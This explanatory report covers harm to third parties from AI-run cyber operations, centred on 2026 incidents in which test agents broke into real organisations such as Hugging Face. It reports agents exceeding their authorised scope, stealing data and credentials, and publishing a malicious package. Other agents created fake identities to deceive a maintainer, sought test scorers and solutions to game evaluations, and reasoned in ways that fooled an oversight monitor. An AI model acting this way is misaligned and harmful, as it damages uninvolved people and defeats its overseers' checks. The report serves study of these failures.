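# Protecting third parties from harm by AI-enabled cyber operations

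## Who is a third party, and how can an AI-run cyber operation harm one?

A cyber operation is a deliberate attempt to get into a computer system, or to copy, change or disrupt what is on it. Criminals and states run such operations, as do security companies that break into a client's systems, with permission, to find the weak points before somebody else does. Language models can now do much of this work with little human direction. An AI agent, unlike a chatbot that only produces text, is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a goal someone has given it. It acts over many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science in *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* that people supply the goal and the means, but "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there".

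In 2026, some AI agents pursued their tasks through computers whose owners had nothing to do with those tasks. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its public list of incidents had 19 entries in early October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report. California's attorney general sued the company in November and cited 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, Inc. Russia reports. These figures measure different things. One incident can affect several organisations, a warning does not prove damage, and the figure of 80 comes from a plaintiff. But even on the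 lowest count, agents intruded on many people who had no part in their tasks.

### A tester, an agent and a stranger's server

Suppose a furniture retailer hires a security tester to find out whether its web shop is safe. Their agreement covers the shop and the ordering system behind it. The tester gives an AI agent the goal of reaching the customer database. In the shop's files, the agent finds a password for a server belonging to a delivery company, where nobody has heard of the test. The agent logs in to see whether that server leads back to the database.

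A third party is any person or organisation affected by the agent that is not one of its principals and has not agreed to be a target. The principals are the parties whose instructions the agent should follow: its developer (the company that trained the model), its operator (whoever runs it on a task) and its user (whoever gives it instructions while it works). One party can fill several of these roles. The tester here is both operator and user, and a company that tries out its own model is both developer and operator. An evaluator (an organisation that tests a model's abilities or behaviour) is often the operator too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that ordinary agency, as with an estate agent, has two roles, and it calls the developer, who defines what the AI agent can do, the "third person in the room". The developer is not a third party in the sense used here, because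 it is one of the agent's principals.

The delivery company fits that definition. The retailer does not, even if it never gives the agent an instruction, because it agreed to the attack. The retailer's customers did not agree to it, so they are third parties too, although their names and addresses are in the database that the agent has permission to reach. Third parties can therefore have data inside the target's own systems as well as outside them, and an agent that stays strictly within its permission may still read it.

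Unlike an owner, a third party had no say in the arrangement. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to the owner, who deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and answers for what it does. Such harm occurs when the agent's actions take the world from a state $s_0$ to a state $s'$ that is worse for the owner, $U(s') < U(s_0)$, and at least one of the actions helped to cause the change. The inequality also works for third-party harm if $U$ is the delivery company's utility. The rest of the definition does not carry over, because an owner chose which resources to give the agent and drew a boundary around the dealings it trusts, while the delivery company did neither. The delivery company is also outside the agreement between retailer and tester. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes such a victim as a stranger to the contract, who must look to the common law for any remedy unless the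 contract provides for outsiders. The mechanisms around agents mostly serve the people who run them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the items it examined, but those items rarely gave the outsider notice, standing or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

Authorisation is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to access or attack a system. The retailer can authorise an attack on its own shop, but neither it nor the tester nor the developer can authorise one on the delivery company's server. A working password is not permission. The scope of an authorisation is the set of systems, actions and effects it covers, and an out-of-scope action is one on a system, or with an effect, that it does not cover. Effects are the easiest part to forget. For example, an agreement may name every server but not cover what happens if one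 crashes.

None of this physically stops the agent, but containment does. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach and affect, which hold whatever the agent decides. If the tester's machine had been able to connect only to the shop, the password for the delivery company would have been useless from there.

Many operations are run to test the model itself rather than to serve a client. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a target system. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) built fifteen of these exercises for *Who Owns This Agent?* and ran them in their own isolated environment. An agent can solve most of them in two or three steps. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network of many computers. A production system, by contrast, is a live system that an organisation relies on. To measure a model's worst-case capabilities,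 evaluators often switch off its cyber classifier, a separate filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests or outputs. This is reasonable on a sealed range, but it means that an agent that reaches a production system during a test may have fewer restraints than the version on sale.

### Intended harm, overreach and spillover

Harm to third parties has three causes. A principal may want to cause it (intended harm), the agent may go beyond its task (overreach), or an authorised action may have effects that spread beyond its target (spillover).

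Intended harm is the familiar kind. Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which a group suspected of having Chinese state backing used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. They also cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. All of these victims were third parties in the sense above, since none had agreed to be a target. In such cases the agent does what its operator asks, so any restraint has to come from someone else, usually the developer.

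The furniture retailer's case is overreach, because the tester asked for a route to a database and the agent added the visit to the delivery company on its own. Live Science reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending similarly broke into an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and accessed three other government systems. Overreach also covers an agent that mistakes a stranger's system for part of its task, and one that follows a hostile instruction planted on a web page (prompt injection). The person who planted the instruction does want the harm, but is not a principal. Chocron and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which the operator's account remains responsible for the session while the outside attacker is the proximate cause.

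Spillover is harder to see, because nobody has to break a rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a purchasing agent whose order changes the vendor's book, a rival's revenue and perhaps the safety of the workers who use the goods, although none of them was a party to the delegation behind the order. Economists call such a harm an externality. The book writes the expected harm to each party as a product,

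expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority to act × propagation,

and sums it over every party that the action reaches. Propagation is the factor that separates an agent from a clerk, since the agent in the example had placed forty orders before anyone looked. The formula does have a gap for present purposes. It starts from the probability of a failure, and spillover needs none: a correctly placed order still takes a sale from a rival, and a correctly run stress test can still knock a neighbour offline. *EEFA* (2026), a scheme for judging the conduct of agents, comes closer, because it marks an agent on whether it declines harmful actions "even when such actions are technically within scope". Among the things it looks for are recognition of indirect harm, awareness of what cannot be undone, and proportionality.

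States' cyber operations also harm third parties, with or without AI. The 2017 NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026).

The line between overreach and spillover depends on how the scope is worded. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Anyone may read a public news page once, but the ten-thousandth request may exceed the task or may just be an unlucky way of doing it. Which one it is depends on whether the instructions covered the number of requests, and they often do not.

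The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Containment works well against overreach. It does less against intended harm, because the person who would set the limits wants the damage. It helps against spillover only if whoever set the limits considered the operation's effects as well as which addresses it could reach. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead divides causes into factors in the system, factors in the context (external conditions and the agent's inputs) and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. An investigator needs that division to find out why a particular agent went wrong, and a single case of overreach may well involve all three. For the delivery company, it matters more whether anyone meant to attack it and whether anyone had given permission.

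### The parties at risk

Third parties come into an operation by different routes, and the route has a good deal to do with what happens to them.

- An organisation that the agent mistakes for its target. An agent that should be attacking a simulated company attacks a real one, which has happened in tests.
- An organisation that holds something useful to the task. An OpenAI model downloaded hospital-bed data covering 24 years from a government site that had at first blocked its request, Financiarul reports; Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, belongs here as well.
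- Someone whose machine or account serves as a relay. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes nearly 20,000 posts that agents left on a German website in order to communicate with each other.
- People who install tainted software. An agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Live Science, and the users of that project would have been next in line.
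- People whom the agent deceives. In the same set of AISI incidents, agents created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into accepting the changes.
- People whose data the agent exposes. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, as Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*; the company declined to say whether the images identified real people.
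- Platforms that must clean up. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, Fortune reports, leaving links there to help each other with tasks.

The attempt on the open-source project is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they trust. One such operation can have several kinds of victim. Here the maintainer is deceived, the project has to clean up, and the users would have installed the compromised software.

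The German website also falls into two classes. The letter from the senator's office describes it as abandoned, but another report from Fortune (2026), apparently about the same site, describes a wiki whose moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. One agent then posted a backup page for the others to find. (That report counts more than 15,000 edits; the two totals may reflect different ways of counting.) Someone was evidently still maintaining the site and had to remove the agents' pages.

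Third parties in all seven classes vary in size, which affects how well they can detect and respond to an intrusion. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion with its own staff and began to reconstruct what the agents had done. A teacher who runs a wiki has no security team and may mistake thirty strange edits for ordinary vandalism.

Chocron and colleagues classify many of these harms differently because they aim to trace a harmful agent back to the account that runs it. They first divide harms by whether the operator intended them, then sort the unintended ones by where the failure began. Agent-side failures include a misread goal or a harmful intermediate objective. Operator-side failures include an endless retry loop or a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints". Environment-side failures come from content that redirects the agent. They sort intended harms by target: systems,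 individuals, collectives (such as the readers of a forum flooded with fake personas), commons such as open-knowledge sites, and other AI systems.

Their taxonomy classifies victims only when somebody meant to harm them. Their paper treats Hugging Face as a case of unintended harm, which the taxonomy sorts by what failed, with no category for Hugging Face's relation to the agents. This makes sense for tracing, because their method relies on placing distinctive text where the agent will read it, and when the operator is malicious, the target determines where that text can go. But intent is what a victim is least able to observe, because the logs of an espionage campaign and those of a test gone astray can look much alike. Sorting third parties by their relation to the operation works whether or not anyone intended harm.

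Chocron and colleagues also classify out-of-scope actions as operator failures and harmful intermediate objectives as agent failures, whereas overreach covers both. Keeping them together seems right while the facts are unsettled, because the parties often dispute whether the fault lay in the instructions or the model. Their unintended branch also consists entirely of failures, so it has no obvious place for spillover from an action that went as planned. Their scheme is broader in one respect, since it counts market manipulation and romance scams as agent-initiated harm, and neither requires a break-in.

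### What the harm consists of

Loss of secrecy is the most obvious kind of harm. Financiarul reports that in one of the cases OpenAI rated critical, a model looking for public information ended up inside an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. The severity depends on what the data contains. The Australian portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems with individual claims and payments, but the California lawsuit alleges, according to Inc. Russia, that some of the intrusions reached employees' personal data.

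Altering data can do more harm than copying it, because the victim keeps relying on the altered data. The model that took the 147,451 rows also made changes to the system, and it kept its access even after the changes were undone. An agent can also cause an outage without intruding on a system. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. Deception harms people directly, and it also damages the trust that volunteer projects depend on, since a maintainer who has dealt with an invented contributor has reason to doubt new ones. *EEFA* treats deceiving outsiders to finish a task as a risk with no parallel in passive AI systems.

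An AI-run operation can also harm third parties through theft. On 26 June a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something its task required. Its recorded reasoning includes the question of whether it had permission, followed by three reasons for going ahead without it: that the information was public, that the funds might be stolen anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned them.

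An intrusion also harms the victim by forcing it to investigate, even when the agent took nothing. Until an organisation has checked what the intruder did, it has to treat its passwords as compromised and its records as doubtful. In the terms of *Owner-Harm*, its utility has already fallen. Chocron and colleagues note that every such incident needs its own investigation across organisations, each with separate records, expertise, permissions and delays. The developer's own search gives some idea of the scale. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to establish what its agents had done. The groups it alerted may each need to run a separate search, and some of those searches will find nothing.

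Nayak and colleagues, who write about states' autonomous cyber weapons, classify harm by the sector it strikes: infrastructure, democratic processes, finance, healthcare or supply chains. They give each harm a severity between 0 and 1 and a reach that is local, national or transnational. Their grid crosses six modes of weapon, such as self-replicating or multi-stage, with the five sectors, and they say the scores are illustrative. Classifying by sector captures a difference that a list of technical effects leaves out, since an hour's outage can do more harm at a hospital than at a furniture shop. But the grid fits the victims of 2026 poorly. A chemistry wiki belongs to none of the five sectors, and neither does a person whose wallet was used for an agent's purchases.

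### Why one party is rarely alone

Even a careful tester with a narrow agreement works on systems that other people share. Much of the web runs on shared hosting, where one company's machines carry the sites and programs of many customers. A customer can authorise a test of its own site, but not of the host's machine or of the other customers on it, whose names it probably does not know. The attack on Hugging Face reached systems belonging to several owners. OpenAI (2026) wrote in late July of "impact to other third parties". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said in its later technical report that the agents had also accessed a customer of the computing provider Modal Labs and the account of a user of another, unnamed service.

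Package registries spread harm further. A registry is a public store from which programmers, and increasingly their automated tools, fetch ready-made software components. The California suit names one of them, RubyGems, which serves the programming language Ruby. A harmful component reaches whoever installs it, and installations can happen automatically, within minutes and in any country. The uploader cannot ask those people for permission, because nobody knows in advance who they are. An agreement to test one firm therefore cannot cover a component uploaded to a public registry, even if the tester means to target only that firm.

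Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system, also cause trouble because they work for whoever holds them. People reuse passwords and forget keys they have left in shared files. The requests to Vanderbilt's news page wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read, which created a risk for another system. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the agent behind the Hugging Face breach had also accessed four other public services. An agent can use a key it finds to continue its task, but nothing in the key shows whether its owner has agreed to the test.

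## What happens when an agent takes real organisations for part of an exercise?

An agent that assumes every computer it can reach is part of a test has no reason to check whether the owners agreed to take part. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI made this mistake and entered the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic's cases are the best documented. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The systems belonged to three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside company that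 makes such tests and helps run them. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed until the review. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the cyber classifiers that accompany the commercial versions.

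### What the count covers

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a model under test will attack an outside organisation. The total covers cyber evaluation runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many of them actually had an open connection. A model on a properly sealed range cannot reach anybody, so each sealed run in the total lowers the rate without showing what the model would do if it had access. The six runs are also not independent. Four were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company, so counting incidents instead of runs gives three incidents, or 1 in 47,000.

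The number of known intrusions has also risen. In August, while putting together transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, nearly three thousand times lower than the July rate, even though more intrusions were known by then.

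The most useful figure for a third party is how often an agent harms strangers when it can reach them. The nearest available figure comes from a July exercise in which AISI, the British government institute, deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate can't be compared directly with the low July figure, because it covers one model on one exercise and "unsanctioned actions" includes more than break-ins. But it does suggest that the July figure is low in large part because the ranges were sealed. Other evaluators have started checking too. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations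 had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The four incidents

In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that also belonged to a live web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into the fictional company's chat application and find a certain user's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account, and it stopped when the site's backend no longer responded. The model broke into the real company's systems in all four runs. Across those runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact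 it had identified.

Mythos 5 harmed third parties while trying to reach a fictional target. It chose to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and expected the target's staff to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts this required, and at one stage looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was public for a little under an hour, and in that time 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. This was fortunate, since an ordinary programmer would probably have installed the package without that isolation. Even so, one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database.

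The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability. Its target machine was set to run for 24 hours and shut down mid-task. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason about whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its own belonged to other contestants. It also got into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Some time later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

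The January incident, which the first review missed, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. It tried to abort seven more times. It also searched elsewhere, found a stranger's machine, and used a password stored there to become its administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

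In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside the exercise after it failed to breach its intended target or the target shut down or broke. The Mythos 5 incident is harder to classify because Anthropic is unsure whether a package on the registry was the intended solution. An open connection seems particularly risky when an exercise has no solution left inside it.

### The same environment at other developers

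Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI (2026) made public on 4 August. It was almost the same as Anthropic's. A prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website and then used credentials it found to operate the site. The two incidents may concern the same company, though neither developer names it. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf" on its victim's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Those instances could have been OpenAI's models, but they could just as well have been the other three Claude runs.

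The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. OpenAI confirms the intrusion, the open connection and the clash of names. Irregular found that the damage went no further than the site's own data, but OpenAI reported this finding while Irregular's audit was still under way. OpenAI does not name the model or give the number of runs. It adds that Irregular had reported related incidents at other labs from the same test environment, but does not name the labs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari), a newspaper article, lists Meta's Muse Spark among similar cases, which is weaker evidence than a statement by Meta or Irregular would be. For its own fourth incident, Anthropic mentions only "the same evaluation partner", but SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names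 Irregular as the builder of all four exercises.

The public record contains almost nothing from the victims. Anthropic does not identify them, and the two it had reached by 30 July had noticed no intrusion. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can partly check that case. The main outside check on the other cases is METR, which signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR published a long report about Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the use of AI in the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes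 it as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. According to Anthropic, Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July, and OpenAI said in August that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations securely. Advice on good practice would be welcome, but it would not replace an account of what went wrong in Irregular's own environment.

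### How the models responded to signs that the target was real

In July Anthropic compared the three models then under discussion. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a production system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The internal research model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

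Experiments in September weaken that comparison. Anthropic restarted each model from chosen points in its own transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence, and counted how often it continued. When the internal research model was restarted at the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its stop in July, which looked encouraging, may therefore have been luck. Anthropic notes that a small chance of stopping can still add up over a long run if each decision is fairly independent of the last. On that assumption, the model would need to take about 120 more actions inside the company's network to reach even odds of having stopped, and it might never stop if the decisions are correlated.

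Mythos 5 at first correctly took the registry's protection against bots as a sign that it was on the real internet. It noted that publishing the package would in that case be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". One step later, it decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified the identity of the websites it visited and took the systems' date, 2026, as proof. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

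Mythos 5 was able to interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed each piece, without context, to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model reached that conclusion in its written reasoning three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect anything real. Shortly after the model had chosen the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Although the evidence kept getting stronger, this share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was uploaded, around action 1,400.

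Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, but in 75% it said that it had permission, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When asked who exactly had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In replays of the attack without such a question, it raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. The reasoning of the early Opus 4.6 never described the systems as simulated or raised the question of authorisation, and it mentioned the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of passages.

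The edits to the transcripts help to separate what the models wrote from what actually governed their behaviour.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Noted that they might be real in about 88%, up from 11%; still went ahead in about 45%, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route; looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% |
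| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Backed off in 0%, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business registered years ago | Acted against the site in about 67%, compared with 69% unedited |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the site forbidding access | Acted against the site in about 23%, nearly always only to read |
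| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Stopped entirely |

For Opus 4.7, a false belief about permission looks like a real cause of the harm, since correcting the belief mostly corrected the behaviour. For Mythos 5, better evidence changed what the model wrote about the systems but barely changed its actions, until a flat statement of fact left no room for interpretation. Anthropic suspects momentum played a part. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

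### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in the model's own dispositions. There is a decent case for this judgement. The models pursued no goals of their own, capture-the-flag exercises consist of attacking other machines as instructed, and test ranges often contain realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is poor evidence that it is real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave much the same account in September, saying that no model had decided to break out and that the models had accepted a false description of where they were. Anthropic also maintains that none of the incidents would have happened on a range isolated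 as intended.

That last claim is surely right, but it settles less than it appears to. The harm needed an open connection and also a model that would use it in this way, and Anthropic's own replays show how much the second condition mattered. At the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package, it declined to proceed in about 23% of replays. Two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, declined every time when Anthropic put them in the same position, with the same misleading prompt and the same history behind them. Only the model had changed. (Being newer is no guarantee, though. At the point where the internal research model turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 nearly always went ahead.)

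By September Anthropic had withdrawn the July judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

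It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise, which is at least suspicious. Anthropic also tried to compare the model's internal state with its words, but found only weak hints of unspoken doubt and considers them inconclusive.

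The charge of recklessness holds even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed that its target was probably simulated. In one exchange it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. Going ahead therefore meant accepting a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's systems, and nothing in a capture-the-flag exercise justifies that risk. When Anthropic pressed the model on why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it stopped or scaled down its actions in 7% of cases. In 56%, it retracted the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated.

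The revised judgement fits Mythos 5 much better than it fits the early Opus 4.6, which tried eight times to leave an exercise that had no working exit. The internal research model also left when it could. Anthropic restarted it from the point just after its target had shut down and offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, which the model used within four turns in every replay. A working exit is part of the test's design, so the operational reading is still fairly strong in these two cases. Opus 4.7 falls somewhere between, because the failure to ask about permission was the model's own, but the prompt also set no limits on where it could search.

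Some of the misalignment also stems from choices Anthropic made in training. Many of its training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may make its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which was true. Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It released the version without those tasks, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now calls removing them a mistake. Whether the fault lay in the test environment or the training makes little difference to the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered, because other people's decisions exposed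 it to the agent in either case.

An agent's false belief can also weaken oversight of its actions. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, an AI system that checks records of agents' work afterwards for sabotage or unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged around 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

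The AISI test makes it even harder to blame everything on a misleading prompt, because its open connection was intentional. Mythos 5 made the attempt on the open-source project, and Kumari reports AISI's finding that it persisted even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged that it might harm them. This seems to conflict with the PyPI replays, where one plain statement of fact stopped the original upload. The two results come from different transcripts and may both be right, but an operator could not safely rely on telling this model the truth to stop it.

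## Why do agents act against third parties they have recognised as out of bounds?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a much clearer idea of whose systems they were in. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the company had no part in their task, but attacked it anyway.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, some public and some private. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must exploit that particular vulnerability to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Around 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without its cyber classifiers. The agents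 left their isolated environment and reached the internet, where they looked for anything that might help them pass.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face, the target, described the same events as the work of a single agent. Its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on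 an outside machine that the agents were using. Some were probably preparation rather than break-ins, because the count begins two days before the agents first got data out of the company's servers.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of what the agents reached. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the code, but the proposed change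 never reached the live platform.

Hugging Face's users lost data too. The agents found 14 of these users' credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them. They downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. One agent put an encrypted copy of a private archive into a public dataset, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These users had even less to do with the test than Hugging Face did, and they could not stop an intruder who came in through the company's own servers.

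Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a narrower intrusion that reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it was still working out whether customers' data was affected, so it isn't surprising that the known damage grew. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, which would have put everyone who downloads them at risk.

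On the way, the agents used several other organisations' systems, mainly as relays. The Modal customer mentioned earlier was running a public application for another hacking test. One agent took control of the customer's container (the isolated unit in which the application ran) and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised. For four days, the agents also stored stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, without the account owner's knowledge. OpenAI found no damage to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account. The agents also passed data through a web-testing service, a screenshot service and public paste sites.

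Nobody has published what recovery cost Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, but that request is little guide to the company's losses. The METR inquiry gives a rough idea of what it costs just to read the records of such an attack. Its three investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time in six days, covered by free credits from OpenAI, and still could not check much of the analysis by hand. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intrusion while also replacing credentials and repairing live systems.

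### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes much the same aim. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. It used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not inspect the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want old records to learn about the scoring.

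On either account, the agents had little reason to expect that Hugging Face held what they needed. Some thought the company might host the scorer or the target programs, but METR could not determine whether they had any grounds for this. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then became a leading coordinator of the attack, had only a vague hope. It knew that another agent had searched one relevant dataset and found nothing, but reasoned that other logs might contain something new, even if they recorded only failures. For this kind of agent, imagining that a third party might hold something useful is evidently enough reason to break in.

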